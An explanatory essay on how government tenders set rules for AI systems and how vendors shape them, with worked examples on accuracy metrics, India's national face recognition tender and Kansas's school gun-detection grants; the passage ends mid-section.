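# How Government Tenders Set AI Policy, How Vendors Shape Them, and Whether Buyers Can Check Vendor Claims

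## How a tender sets rules for AI, and where vendors come in

Public procurement is how governments and other public bodies buy goods, services and building works from private suppliers. For purchases above a small sum, the buyer normally publishes a tender, an invitation to bid with documents that set out what the buyer wants and how it will choose. (Americans usually call it a solicitation or a request for proposal, RFP.) Lawmakers wrote procurement rules with purchases such as school buses and office supplies in mind, to promote aims such as open competition, fair treatment of bidders and value for money. Public bodies now also buy artificial intelligence under these rules, such as software that flags suspicious benefit payments, estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend, or compares faces in the street with a police list.

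Software of this kind takes over judgments that officials used to make. Somebody has to decide how often it may be wrong and about whom, and what a person can do about a wrong result. If no statute settles these questions, the tender usually has to, and the vendor's design settles whatever the tender leaves open. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) concluded in *Procurement as Policy* that officials are often making public policy when they think they are only making a purchase. How far this is true depends on what happens at each stage of a purchase and who takes part.

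### The stages of a purchase

Suppose a state welfare department wants software to find fraudulent benefit claims. Its statement of need already reflects a choice, since it could instead have hired more caseworkers or looked for families who receive less than the law allows them. Vendors influence this stage through ordinary selling, such as demonstrations, free trials and estimates of what fraud costs. Bribes and promises of jobs are clearly improper, and gifts of software fall somewhere between the two. The New Orleans police used predictive policing software donated by Palantir, and because no money changed hands, it never went through the city's usual checks, including debate and approval by the council. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) recounts that case and reports, from interviews with nineteen employees of seven US cities, that many AI systems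 are acquired without a competitive tender.

Before it publishes anything, the department may hold a market consultation, in which it talks with vendors about what it could buy. Indian law puts no restriction on such talks, according to the India chapter of Chambers' *Public Procurement 2026* (2026), a legal guide. In the United States, Part 11 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), as rewritten in *FAR Overhaul*, requires federal agencies to use market research when they specify their needs. A vendor can properly warn that no product on sale explains its scores in plain words, or that a requirement would double the price. But vendors have a stake in what the department believes is possible, and nobody has to invite the benefit claimants. The talks become improper when one vendor gets information that its rivals lack, or when the tender includes draft wording that a vendor supplied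 to describe its own product.

In the tender's specification, the department decides what the product must do, including which frauds to look for, how accurate the software must be and what records it must keep. Buyers often leave out how caseworkers will interact with the software. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, point out that the vendor's designers then decide this, and that a caseworker with the formal power to overrule the software may be unable to do so because the screen is confusing or there is too little time. They want buyers to turn each principle into a requirement and each requirement into a clause. For accountability, for instance, a clause would require the software to let an operator override every recommendation and to log both the recommendation and the final decision. Their proposal is conceptual,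 and they leave testing it to future work.

Eligibility criteria, such as turnover, past projects or certificates, determine who may bid. A buyer has good reason to want a firm that will still exist in five years. Governments also use the criteria for industrial policy. India's General Financial Rules, in the Ministry of Finance's *GFR updated up to 31.01.2026* (2026), bar global tenders for purchases up to 200 crore rupees (2 billion) unless the buyer justifies an exception and gets it approved. This is the easiest stage for a vendor to influence the outcome, because the criteria can exclude rivals before any bids are compared. An established supplier may suggest that every bidder be required to show three similar government projects, knowing that no other bidder can. Taken far enough, such suggestions produce criteria that only one company meets, as with Kansas's grants for gun detection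 in schools.

After a buyer publishes a tender, vendors can send pre-bid queries, which are written questions or requests for changes. Indian buyers must also hold pre-bid meetings. British buyers usually share their answers with every bidder, according to Tender Gazette's *Glossary of UK public procurement*. Many queries help the public. For example, a vendor who asks "95% accurate on which claims?" has found a real gap in the tender. Other queries ask the buyer to remove an audit or lower a standard, and the buyer may agree in a short amendment. All this is lawful, and Indian ministries must publish their amendments on a central portal, though few people outside the trade are likely to read them.

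Before bids arrive, the department needs to decide what evidence it will accept for vendors' performance claims: the company's own figures, a laboratory report, or a trial on the department's own files. A vendor allowed to choose the test data will choose data that flatter its product. The scoring method then determines how much quality counts against price. On India's Government e-Marketplace, an online store that central ministries must use for anything it stocks, an order above 10 lakh (1 million) rupees goes to the cheapest offer that meets the specification. Under that method, a system that falsely accuses half as many people gains no advantage unless the specification asked for fewer false accusations. Some buyers add a pre-award test, a trial of the bidders' systems whose results count in the choice.

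When the buyer chooses a winner, the Indian rules require it to record its reasons "in precise terms". The buyer can sometimes award a contract directly, without competition, for example when only one supplier holds the rights to the technology or when the new purchase has to fit an existing system. A vendor whose earlier product stores the department's files in a closed format may therefore lawfully get the next contract without competing for it.

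The contract settles what the tender left open, such as access to data and the right to audit. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, treats contracting as a moment of democratic authorization. It argues that contracts should list forbidden uses as well as intended ones, so that nobody can turn a tool for assessment into a tool for punishment without due process. Vendors press for their standard terms and for trade secrecy. They have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods from competitors, but secrecy may leave the buyer unable to explain its own decisions.

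At acceptance, the buyer checks the delivered system. If the vendor picks the test cases, this check only repeats the sales demonstration. At renewal, the buyer can in principle revisit every earlier choice, but by then the staff know the software and leaving it costs money. The product may also have changed. Johnson and colleagues report that vendors increasingly add AI features to existing contracts without telling the public or city staff. As a remedy, *The urban right to AI* proposes reviewing systems periodically and deciding again whether to commission them after they change.

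### What "95% accuracy" settles

Suppose the welfare department writes: "The system must detect fraudulent claims with 95% accuracy." Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly. If the department receives 10,000 claims and 500 of them are fraudulent, three very different products meet the requirement exactly.

| Product | Frauds caught (of 500) | Honest claims flagged (of 9,500) | Wrong results | Accuracy |
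|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 480 | 500 | 95% |
| B | 250 | 250 | 500 | 95% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 500 | 95% |

Product A catches nearly every fraud but wrongly flags 480 honest households. Product C classifies every claim as honest, so it catches no fraud. The person who wrote the tender requirement didn't choose among these outcomes, so that choice falls to whoever configures the software, normally someone who works for the vendor. If the tender had set figures for the share of frauds caught and the share of honest claims flagged, the department would have made the decision, and someone there would have had to defend it.

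The line also doesn't specify whose claims the vendor must use for the test. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery shops serving Muslim East African communities from the food stamp programme, relying on a system that searched transactions for fraud. The department cited large purchases minutes apart and payments in even dollar amounts. But the customers often shopped in groups, made few trips because they lacked transport, and ordered halal meat by the dollar instead of by the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger, who retell the case, observe that choosing between one model for everybody and separate models for different groups is a policy decision. Choosing the test population is also a policy decision, and a buyer who doesn't name one leaves that decision to the vendor.

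The word "fraudulent" may refer to claims that a court found to be fraudulent or to claims that caseworkers stopped. If it refers to claims that caseworkers stopped, the software scores well by repeating their suspicions, including the unfounded ones. Tools that predict reoffending have the same defect. Their designers count new arrests because nobody can observe every crime, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

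### Match threshold, FPIR and TPIR

In face recognition, the same choice is made through a single setting, the match threshold. The software gives each comparison of two faces a similarity score and reports a match when the score is above the threshold. At a given threshold, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not on the list that still return a match. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are on the list that correctly return them.

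Suppose police cameras scan 10,100 faces, of which 100 belong to people on a list and 10,000 do not. With the threshold at 80, the software finds 90 of the 100 (a TPIR of 90%) and wrongly reports 100 of the 10,000 (an FPIR of 1%). More than half of the 190 alerts are therefore wrong, even with an FPIR of only 1%. With the threshold at 90, the software finds 70 of the 100 (TPIR 70%) and wrongly reports 10 of the 10,000 (FPIR 0.1%). Only 10 of the 80 alerts are now wrong, but the software misses 20 more people on the list. Which setting is better depends on whether the list holds suspected murderers or people with unpaid fines, and on what officers do after an alert. A tender that requires a TPIR of 90% and doesn't mention FPIR in effect sets the lower threshold.

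Vendors' default settings can also set the rules. Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, had a default match threshold of 80%, although Amazon's guide recommended 99% or more for many police uses. Using the default, researchers at the ACLU, a civil liberties group, found that the software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with people in a database of arrestees, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 5%. The errors disproportionately affected African-American and Latino members.

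### The argument that procurement makes policy

Mulligan and Bamberger treat the Rekognition default as one of many examples of a value judgment that reaches government inside a product. They argue from administrative law, which requires a US agency to give reasons when it makes policy that binds people, and often to publish a proposal and take comments. Courts can strike down a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency cannot show how it reasoned. But matters relating to contracts are exempt from the public-comment procedure. A choice about risk or error that would need a public record if an agency made it by regulation may therefore get none if it comes with a purchased product.

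Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used at sentencing to estimate the risk of reoffending. A defendant named Loomis challenged it as far as the state's supreme court, but the courts never established how it took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had ever deliberated about the question. They also cite Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply both the algorithm and the details of its development.

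On this view, buying software to manage supply lines or monitor computer security is largely management support rather than policy. The boundary depends on two questions drawn from court decisions: whether a choice limits what officials can do later, and whether it picks one way of carrying out a general rule over others. In the most useful of these cases, the Department of Agriculture had required "appropriate" fences around dangerous animals, then set the height at eight feet in an internal memorandum. Judge Richard Posner held that turning a general norm into a number in this way is legislating, and that the department needed a fuller procedure. A tender clause that turns "accurate" into 95% seems to do the same thing.

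Mulligan and Bamberger mostly describe officials who give up their responsibilities. *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose* (Sinha, 2025) is more accusing and argues that vendors have taken charge. It holds that a state should first define its problem through consultation, then study possible solutions, and only then fix a vendor's scope of work. Sinha argues that this order has reversed because only a handful of companies can meet tightly drawn requests for proposals, and those companies bring their own idea of what the problem is. Sinha's example is digital identity, where many states bought systems that shut people out and enable surveillance, even though designs that protect privacy have existed for years. The article warns of a repeat in the European Union, where the European Commission has committed €1.3 billion to AI and related digital systems for 2025 to 2027 and, in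 Sinha's view, chose AI as the answer before assessing particular needs.

This is an opinion article, and it does not follow any one tender from a vendor's pitch to the published text. The identity example is consistent with the claim that vendors drive the agenda, but a government that wanted surveillance would have bought the same systems. Sinha ultimately blames states that fail to demand higher standards from their suppliers.

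The argument needs more evidence from the tenders themselves. Aakansha Natani, Siddhi Wadekar and Sujal Deoda, of the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, looked for it in India, which has no dedicated AI law. They asked where the governance of AI emerges while formal regulation is still taking shape. They collected public tender documents for AI systems from central and state agencies and studied the wording, partly by computer and partly by reading it as policy. Their paper won a prize at the India Public Policy Network conference in June 2026.

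In its summary, IIIT Hyderabad (2026) calls the study exploratory and gives neither the number of tenders nor a breakdown of their requirements. Deccan Chronicle's *Contracts May Shape Use Of AI In Governance, Say Experts* reports that tenders often contain requirements on standards, accountability, compliance and performance. This supports the claim that Indian tenders contain rules for AI, but it doesn't show whether officials enforce those rules or who first suggested them.

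### The case for vendors' involvement

Buyers need vendors' knowledge. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on early warning systems for students, reports that many agencies are short of technical staff and see buying from a vendor as the only workable option. Mulligan and Bamberger also grant that buying ready-made products often reflects a realistic view of what an agency can do. A department that wrote its specification without consulting anyone might well ask for something impossible or outdated.

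American rules go further and build vendors' advice into the process. Under *FAR Overhaul*, agencies should give potential bidders an opportunity to comment on requirements, should not dictate detailed designs too early, and should, where appropriate, modify their requirements so that commercial products can meet them. The government is also inviting comment on the buying rules themselves. *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (Wakeman, 2026) reported the start of formal rulemaking in June, and an October commentary in FedScoop, *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026), urged companies to comment. A company that comments openly, under its own name, does what any citizen may do with a proposed regulation, but advice that leaves no record and consultations that only sellers attend are a problem.

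A second defence is that a specification may merely carry out a policy already decided. If a legislature has ordered checks for benefit fraud, the software is a means of doing them, like a filing system. The US Internal Revenue Service has made this argument for its own predictive models, which it described as internal enforcement policy that needs no public feedback during development. The defence holds where the law has set both the aim and the tolerable error. It fails for the invented welfare department, because an order to look for fraud does not settle whether errors affecting 480 honest households are acceptable.

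Extra hearings and written justifications could also push more AI purchases out of the tender process if they apply only to formal tenders. Many of the city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed already find competitive tenders slow and cumbersome, and use other routes.

### Rules against specifications that fit one product

The usual legal safeguard is narrower than this debate and mainly limits requirements written around one brand or supplier. Under Rule 144 of India's General Financial Rules, buyers should describe a purchase, as far as practicable, in objective, functional, generic and measurable terms, without requiring a particular brand or including superfluous features. US agencies may not write requirements around a brand or feature peculiar to one manufacturer unless it is essential and market research indicates that other products will not do. *11.105 Items peculiar to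 one manufacturer* (2026) also requires them to document the reasons and, above $25,000, to post them. The UK's Procurement Act 2023, which covers most public buyers outside Scotland, forbids references to a trade mark, producer or place of origin unless the buyer needs them to make its requirements understood. Even then, suppliers of equivalent products must not be disadvantaged. Article 42 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive contains a similar ban, which also covers processes characteristic of one supplier. It allows exceptions if the subject of the contract justifies them, or if no precise description is possible and the buyer adds the words "or equivalent".

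These rules deal well with a tender that names a brand, but less well with one that lists a dozen reasonable-looking requirements that only one product meets in full, because the buyer can defend each one. They are also rules about competition, and Mulligan and Bamberger note that US law generally lets only disappointed competitors challenge a contracting decision. If every bidder's software flags too many honest claimants, no competitor has a reason to sue, and the claimants have no standing to do so.

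## India's national face recognition tender

The Hyderabad study found rules for AI in Indian tenders but did not establish who first suggested them. For one large police tender, the buyer's documents and several years of press reports show who asked for some of the rules. Between 2019 and 2021 the National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), an office of India's home ministry that runs national police databases, published three versions of a tender for a national Automated Facial Recognition System. Vendors met the bureau's officials, complained about the terms and proposed new ones, and the bureau adopted some of their proposals.

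### What the system had to do in 2019

The first version was NCRB's *Request For Proposal To procure National Automated Facial Recognition System (AFRS)*, a 172-page document published around the start of July 2019. The bureau wanted police to identify criminals, missing people and unidentified bodies by comparing a picture with a central database of photographs. The database would hold 10 million images at first and up to 50 million later. Every police station in the country would have access, and up to 2,500 people could use the system at once. Officers would also have a mobile app that could photograph a face and return any match.

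The software had to take faces from CCTV and "generate alerts if a blacklist match is found". It also had to search recorded video, including feeds from private organisations. Police would add photographs from newspapers and raids, pictures "sent by people", and sketches. The system would compare these images with photographs held by the passport office, the prisons, a government portal for missing children and the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), which links police stations across India. The bureau also listed "any other image database available with police/other entity". Because passport photographs were included, the police could have searched the faces of millions of people never suspected of a crime.

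The software had to cope with poor light, images of 300 by 300 pixels, beards, make-up, ageing and plastic surgery, and to recognise people "regardless of vantage point and facial changes". The functional requirements specified accuracy only as a "high recognition rate". Yet in a passage on data standards, the bureau acknowledged that "Computer based face recognition has reasonable accuracy under controlled conditions only", which street cameras do not provide.

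The technical requirements set no limit on false matches, and the bureau did not ask bidders for error rates by sex, age, skin tone or region. Pam Dixon, head of the research group World Privacy Forum, criticised the tender in *The importance of Doing No Harm* (2019) for proposing no restrictions on use and no privacy protections. The bureau did require passwords, encryption and access controls, which keep outsiders away from the data but don't determine what an authorised officer may search for.

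### How the bureau planned to test bidders

The bureau gave quality 70% of the final score and price 30%, so a better system could beat a cheaper one. Most of the quality score depended on a live demonstration, in which bidders would receive at least a million of the bureau's own photographs and search them in front of a committee. The demonstration was a strength of the tender because the buyer chose the test data and the faces were Indian.

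For still photographs, each bidder would run 100 searches, and each search would earn marks as follows, where *t* is the time in seconds and *p* is the position of the right person in the list of results:

marks = 0.3 × (3 − (*t* − 1)) + 0.7 × (3 ÷ *p*)

Software that put the right person first after one second would earn 3 marks, 0.9 for speed and 2.1 for accuracy. If it put that person second, its accuracy marks would fall to 1.05. If it took three seconds instead of one, it would lose only 0.6 marks, so the formula sensibly favoured accuracy over speed.

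But it works only for people in the database, because nobody else has a position in the results. The test therefore left out the FPIR. Software that returned lookalikes for everyone outside the database would have scored as well as software that correctly returned nobody.

The tender also contained plain mistakes. The final scoring formula multiplies by 100 once too often, so a perfect bidder would have scored 10,000 against a pass mark of 70%. The bureau also set three different date limits for evidence from the face recognition tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The tests had to date from 2018 or later under the technical requirements, after 2016 under the eligibility criteria, and 2018 or earlier under the scoring rules.

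### The complaint from Indian start-ups

To bid in 2019, a company needed a turnover of at least 1 billion rupees (100 crore) in each of the past three years and at least fifty full-time computer professionals. The company or its partner in a joint bid also had to have completed three face recognition systems for law enforcement, anywhere in the world, with at least a million faces. At a pre-bid meeting on 25 July 2019, vendors told the bureau that capable Indian start-ups could hardly meet these terms. The Quint's *Face Recognition Tender Harsh on Indian Bidders* quotes an executive who predicted that "only the usual international big players will remain eligible". One company asked what to do if confidentiality agreements prevented it from describing its past projects. Others objected that taking part in NIST's tests was slow and expensive.

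A. Mohan Krishna, the bureau's deputy director, replied that the bureau was "looking for interoperability mainly", meaning other agencies should be able to read its data. That is a good reason to require NIST's file formats, but the vendors also complained about NIST's vendor test, which measures how well software recognises faces and has little to do with exchanging files.

The scoring rules support the vendors' complaint. A bidder needed 70 of 100 preliminary marks before it could give a demonstration. Each past project earned up to ten marks, depending on the size of its database. Suppose an Indian firm barely met the experience requirement, with three police systems of a million faces each, and earned full marks for its proposed standards and staff. It would get two marks for each of those systems.

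| Item | Marks available | Firm without NIST tests | Same firm with NIST tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and hardware | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Team | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Past projects | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| NIST algorithm test | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| NIST vendor test | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 76 |

The eligibility criteria listed taking part in the NIST test as only "desirable", but a firm like this one needed to do so. Otherwise, the committee would not have run the firm's software unless the committee used its power to change the weights. The marks were for participation alone, so a weak algorithm that had taken the tests earned as many as a strong one.

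The bureau also favoured established companies for hardware, writing that brands such as Dell, IBM and HP were "preferred over new entrants which are yet to reach to that level". This is close to what Indian buyers are supposed to avoid under Rule 144 of the General Financial Rules, although it is a preference and not a requirement.

The bureau had some reason to be cautious, because it was buying a system for every police station, with five years of maintenance, and a small firm might go out of business before the contract ended. But turnover and past contracts measure a company's size, and the bureau could already measure the software itself in its live test. It could have run that test first and asked the firms that passed for financial guarantees.

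### The revised tender of June 2020

On 22 June 2020 the bureau cancelled the first tender and issued a revised one. Biometric Update reported in *Requirements for India's national law enforcement face biometrics system updated* that the bureau had halved the turnover requirement to 500 million rupees and exempted officially recognised start-ups from it. International bidders still needed an Indian address, at least one NIST test since 2016 and three past installations for police or government agencies. The changes helped Indian firms and addressed nearly every complaint made in July 2019.

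The other large change was to rule out CCTV. According to the revised text, the project would involve no new cameras, "nor will it connect to any existing CCTV camera anywhere". The bureau also removed the clause on photographs from raids and newspapers. Vendors had little reason to ask for these changes, which made the system smaller. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, had been asking the bureau to withdraw the tender since August 2019, but no published document shows that its letters caused the changes.

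The Internet Freedom Foundation's *NCRB's National Automated Facial Recognition System* compared the two versions and found that other parts of the tender had become vaguer. The new version replaced the list of databases with the phrase "dynamic police databases". It also required the system to accept images and videos from crime scenes and connect to police "crime analytics solutions", a term the bureau left undefined. An officer could therefore no longer receive live alerts from a camera but could still search for everyone in its footage. The Foundation also noticed that the bureau had deleted the international technical standards from the requirements, and could find no reason for the change. A plausible explanation is that vendors had objected strongly to NIST's standards at the 2019 meeting, but the bureau has not confirmed this.

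### The 333 queries

The bureau held another meeting with vendors in July 2020. Biometric Update's *Biometric facial recognition contracts from Indian government for police and railways* lists the French firms Idemia and Thales, Japan's NEC, AnyVision, Tech5 and the Indian state company Becil among the companies that asked questions. The companies learned that about 80,000 people at 16,000 police stations and 7,000 other offices would use the system. Twenty vendors then put 333 questions or requests for clarification to the bureau. MediaNama, an Indian news site, obtained the bureau's written answers, and Biometric Update's *Biometric accuracy with masks added as criteria* summarised them.

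The bureau granted the request with the most obvious commercial value, which was to add performance on masked faces to the evaluation. Entrackr, an Indian business news site, reported that the idea came from Innefu Labs, a Delhi company that sells face recognition to the Delhi Police. The change also suited larger rivals. NEC had already announced an upgrade for masked faces, and AnyVision had recently said its technology could handle them. Vendors without such software would lose marks, since NIST's tests showed that algorithms tend to do poorly on masked faces unless trained for them.

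This doesn't make the request improper, because in 2020 much of India was wearing masks and the police needed a system that worked on masked faces. But the buyer turned a selling point of a supplier's product into a criterion. A careful buyer would also have asked how many more innocent people the software would wrongly match when it could compare only eyes and foreheads. The answers that became public contain no separate error limit for masked faces.

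They do contain accuracy figures for other faces. The right person must be among the first two results when the photograph shows a face from the front, and among the first ten results in nine searches out of ten when the face is at an angle. These requirements were better than "high recognition rate" because a committee could check them. But both cover only searches for people who are in the database, the same gap as in the 2019 scoring formula. Software that always returns its ten nearest faces can meet the standard for angled faces and still produce ten wrong names whenever police search for someone who isn't in the database.

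The bureau accepted bids from single companies and from joint ventures, which the 2019 rules limited to two members. Vendors had objected to that limit from the start. At the July 2020 meeting Sanjay Mathur, the joint director responsible for CCTNS, said that companies could submit a query about consortia, but that the home ministry had made the decision with advice from its finance division, so the officials who received the queries could not change it themselves. The refusal favoured companies large enough to do most of the work alone. Biometric Update thought that it might exclude the consulting firm EY and the local vendor Vara Technology. The tender had lowered the turnover requirement for Indian firms, but the limit on consortia could still keep one of them out.

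The vendors disagreed about NIST's tests. Some wanted the bureau to stop using the results to judge accuracy, because some Indian companies had never taken part. Another wanted it to accept only recent results, which would favour firms that entered every round. The bureau kept the test for international bidders. Requiring it of Indian firms would exclude companies that might be good at recognising Indian faces, but waiving it would leave the bureau with only the vendors' own accuracy evidence and a single day's demonstration.

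The remaining answers were more technical. The winner would have to build the connections to CCTNS and the national fingerprint system, working with the agencies that ran them. It would not have to connect to a video management system, because the live cameras had been dropped. This spared face recognition companies from also having to supply or integrate video software. Vendors also got the extra time that many had requested in 2019, according to The Quint. The bureau postponed the deadline at least ten times, usually citing administrative reasons.

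Press reports describe only a small fraction of the 333 queries and usually don't name the vendors that sent them. Readers can compare versions of the tender to see what changed, but only a reporter's sources connected the mask requirement with Innefu Labs.

### The missing legal basis

No law in India authorised or regulated a national face recognition system when the bureau published its tender. The Foundation sent a legal notice saying so in August 2019. In November the bureau sent a detailed reply, which it then tried to recall. Joanne D'Cunha's *NCRB finally responds to legal notice on facial recognition* describes the reply and the Foundation's answer. The bureau argued that the system would run on CCTNS, which the cabinet had approved in a 2009 note. The home ministry added that the system only "automates the existing Police procedure of matching suspects' photos with images stored"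 in police databases, according to The Wire's *Govt Extends Bidding Deadline for Facial Recognition Project a Third Time*.

The argument from the cabinet note is weak. In 2017 India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and ruled that any infringement must have a basis in law, be necessary and be proportionate to its aim. Carnegie Endowment (2020) notes that a cabinet note is a procedural document, not a law. Parliament never voted on it, and it predates the face recognition tender by ten years.

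The ministry's other argument, that the system merely automates what police already do, fits only a much smaller system than the one the bureau tried to buy. Police have always compared photographs, and nobody has asked for a law on albums of suspects. But an officer with an album at one station can check a few hundred faces, all of people with a police record. The 2019 tender described a search of a million faces in three seconds, from any station, with passport photographs in the collection.

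The government publicly described a smaller system than the one in its tender. In July 2019, according to Business Insider India, the ministry announced that police would use the system only to trace people who appeared in CCTNS. In March 2020 a home affairs minister, G. Kishan Reddy, told the upper house of Parliament in a written answer that the system would use police records, that only law enforcement agencies would have access to it, and that it would not violate privacy (Rajya Sabha, *Automated facial recognition system*, 2020). The tender still open to bidders that month included passport photographs. Vendors had to price the links to those other databases, so they had reason to ignore the description that legislators were relying on.

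The Foundation's case is uneven too. Its argument that face recognition fails the test of necessity because no system is completely accurate would also rule out police use of witnesses. A fallible tool can still give investigators a lead, provided they check it before acting on it. The Foundation makes a stronger point when it asks who would make them check. In its November 2019 reply, the bureau promised safeguards in a standard operating procedure, which officials can write and change on their own. It responded to the danger of wrong or discriminatory matches by saying that the system would meet NIST standards. Seven months later, it published a revised tender that no longer listed those standards among the technical requirements.

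### The 2021 version and the system in 2026

In September 2021 the bureau issued a third version. It again asked for software that could recognise people behind masks and after plastic surgery, search more than 10 million images and connect to CCTNS, with no link to CCTV cameras. Entrackr reported an estimated cost of 20 crore rupees (200 million). The Foundation had put the budget at 308 crore, but in the 2019 document that figure covers the whole second phase of CCTNS.

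An unnamed senior official told Entrackr that the eligibility criteria now favoured Indian companies and limited foreign ones. Biometric Update's *India's new law enforcement face biometrics RFP* also concluded that the new terms favoured local vendors. However, the terms Entrackr gives as examples are older. The lower turnover requirement and the exemption for start-ups date from June 2020. The ban on agents, licensees and collaborators of foreign firms was already in the 2019 tender, which Indian vendors had criticised for favouring foreign companies.

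That ban protects Indian firms that write their own software, because it stops foreign companies from selling through Indian agents. It also stops Indian resellers from bidding with software they didn't write, so its effect on "Indian companies" depends on which ones the speaker means.

No winner seems to have been made public. Anushka Jain's *RTI to NCRB on AFRS*, a request filed for the Foundation under India's right-to-information law, asked the bureau for the tender's status, a list of bidders and any privacy impact assessment. In June 2026, The Wire's *CISF Proposes Facial Recognition Grid Linked to National Security Database* reported that the bureau already uses the national system to track criminals, identify the dead and find missing people. Biometric Update's *India considers nationwide facial recognition network for airports* describes the system the same way. Neither article names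 a supplier, a price or a starting date.

Both articles also attribute some policing operations in Delhi to the national system, though these probably relied on a different one. Amnesty International's *Facial Recognition Threatens Your Human Rights* records that Innefu Labs supplies the Delhi Police with their own "Advanced Facial Recognition System", which has the same initials. The bureau may well be using some face recognition by now, but there is little evidence that it runs the system described in the tender. Without a published contract, outsiders cannot tell which of the three versions, if any, it received.

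Other agencies have built or planned much of what the bureau removed from its tender. The Central Industrial Security Force, which guards airports, announced in June 2026 that it wants face recognition cameras at major airports. It also plans to connect nearly 150,000 cameras to a centre in Delhi. In July the Delhi Police used face recognition to identify more than 2,500 people at protests, according to the OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500 at Jantar Mantar* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The Delhi Police said in 2022 that they treated a similarity of 80% as a positive identification. The bureau had left this kind of match threshold out of its requirements.

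The Reporters' Collective's July 2026 investigation, *Banned in Europe, Scanning Faces in India*, found that India's data protection law exempts police so broadly that police face recognition remains effectively unregulated. If one agency promises in its tender not to connect its system to cameras, that promise does not bind other agencies.

### Software that drafts the tenders

In May 2026 the National e-Governance Division, part of India's electronics and IT ministry, invited bids for an AI tool to help officials write tenders. Officials will enter a project's needs, and the software will draft the tender and suggest eligibility criteria, contract clauses and scoring. It will also use procurement rules and records of past purchases to check for compliance gaps. The division says the tool will support officials, who must review and approve everything. The division aims to cut drafting time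 by up to 80% and significantly reduce pre-bid queries, according to The Free Press Journal's *Five Firms Shortlisted For Govt AI Procurement Platform*.

Five companies passed the initial scrutiny: Cactus Technology Solutions, CoRover, Kyndryl Solutions, NEC Corporation India and Innefu Labs. All five belong to the ministry's panel of six approved AI vendors. NEC and Innefu Labs sell face recognition and took an interest in the bureau's tender. Innefu Labs proposed one of the tender's requirements.

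Fewer vendor queries could be a good thing if software catches drafting errors first. Had software flagged that the 2019 tender's scoring formula came out at 10,000, or that the tender gave three dates for the NIST tests, vendors would have had less to ask and officials would have had more time for queries about substance. A tool that reminds officials to set a limit on false matches might also do more for the public than a long meeting with vendors.

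The target is the weak point because a count of queries treats a question about a wrong date the same as a request to add masks or admit consortia. Officials could lower the count by writing clearer tenders, but they could also do it by allowing less time for questions and giving shorter answers, which would improve nothing. The 333 queries to the bureau, though poorly reported, are the reason outsiders know as much as they do about who wanted what. Talks before publication left no comparable record.

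Vendors will still care how tenders are worded when they send fewer queries, and some of their influence could move into the tool. Its supplier will develop and maintain the software that suggests how much turnover to require, how many past projects to ask for and which tests to accept. Even without bad faith, software that learns from past tenders will tend to repeat them, including rules like the bureau's demand for three earlier installations. A suggestion that appears in a hundred drafts has far more effect than one vendor's query about one tender, and competitors would have no document to object to. If Innefu Labs or NEC wins, a company that sells to the police will maintain the software that proposes terms for police purchases.

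The division has so far kept the usual record of its answers to vendors in its own purchases. It published its answers to queries about the AI panel in NeGD's *Corrigendum/Addendum* (2025). For the drafting tool, Public Services Map's *RFQ for AI-BASED RFP AUTHORING TOOL* (2026) lists a response to pre-bid queries dated 10 June, five days before bids were due. This purchase was a limited tender, in which the buyer invites selected suppliers, and the online pre-bid meeting took place three days after publication.

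Once the tool is in use, the ministry could keep the same kind of record by publishing, with each tender, the clauses the software suggested and the changes officials made. It could also bar the tool's supplier from bidding on tenders the tool has drafted, or at least require the supplier to disclose its role.

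## Kansas grants for AI gun detection in schools

In Kansas, one vendor's terms reached the state budget before any buyer had written a tender, whereas the Indian vendors made their known requests after the bureau had published one. In spring 2024 the Kansas legislature offered schools up to $5 million for software that spots guns in security camera footage, under criteria that only ZeroEyes met. Military veterans founded the company, based in Conshohocken, Pennsylvania, after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida.

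ZeroEyes' software searches images from a school's existing cameras for guns held in the open. It cannot detect a gun in a bag or holster. When the software detects a possible gun, it sends the image to the company's operations centre, where former soldiers and police officers judge whether the gun is real. If they think it is, they alert the school and the police. The company claims this can take as little as three to five seconds, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Kobach opens up funding for AI gun detection software* (2026).

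### How the criteria reached the budget

Carpenter (2024) reported in *Kansas bill dangles cash to persuade K-12 school districts* that ZeroEyes hired four lobbyists in Kansas and others in more than a dozen states. In February 2024 its chief strategy officer, Kieran Carroll, gave a live demonstration to the House committee on school budgets. The chair, Kristey Williams, had invited him to an "informational" hearing, a format that gave rival vendors no chance to speak. Carroll estimated that covering 25 cameras in each of the state's 1,300 school buildings would cost $8.5 million a year.

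An early draft named ZeroEyes as the only eligible supplier. Legislators then removed the name and kept a list of criteria. *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states* (Lieb and Hanna, Associated Press, 2024) reports that the company had promoted those criteria to them. Williams told senators that student safety could not wait for ordinary bidding and that she saw no alternative product.

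The Kansas legislature approved these requirements by 115 to 2 in the House and 35 to 2 in the Senate. The requirements were one clause about software in a $6.6 billion school budget, and few legislators would have rejected the whole budget over it.

The clause also narrowed an existing grant programme. The year before, 188 districts had requested a total of $14 million from the same $5 million fund for all kinds of security projects. Now they could use the money only for defibrillators, gun detection software that met the criteria, and cameras compatible with that software.

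### What the criteria measured

The governor copied all nine of the bill's criteria into her veto message, printed in the Kansas Register as *Message from the Governor* (2024). The first required the software to work with a school's existing cameras. This saves money, but the bill set no standard for how well it had to work with them.

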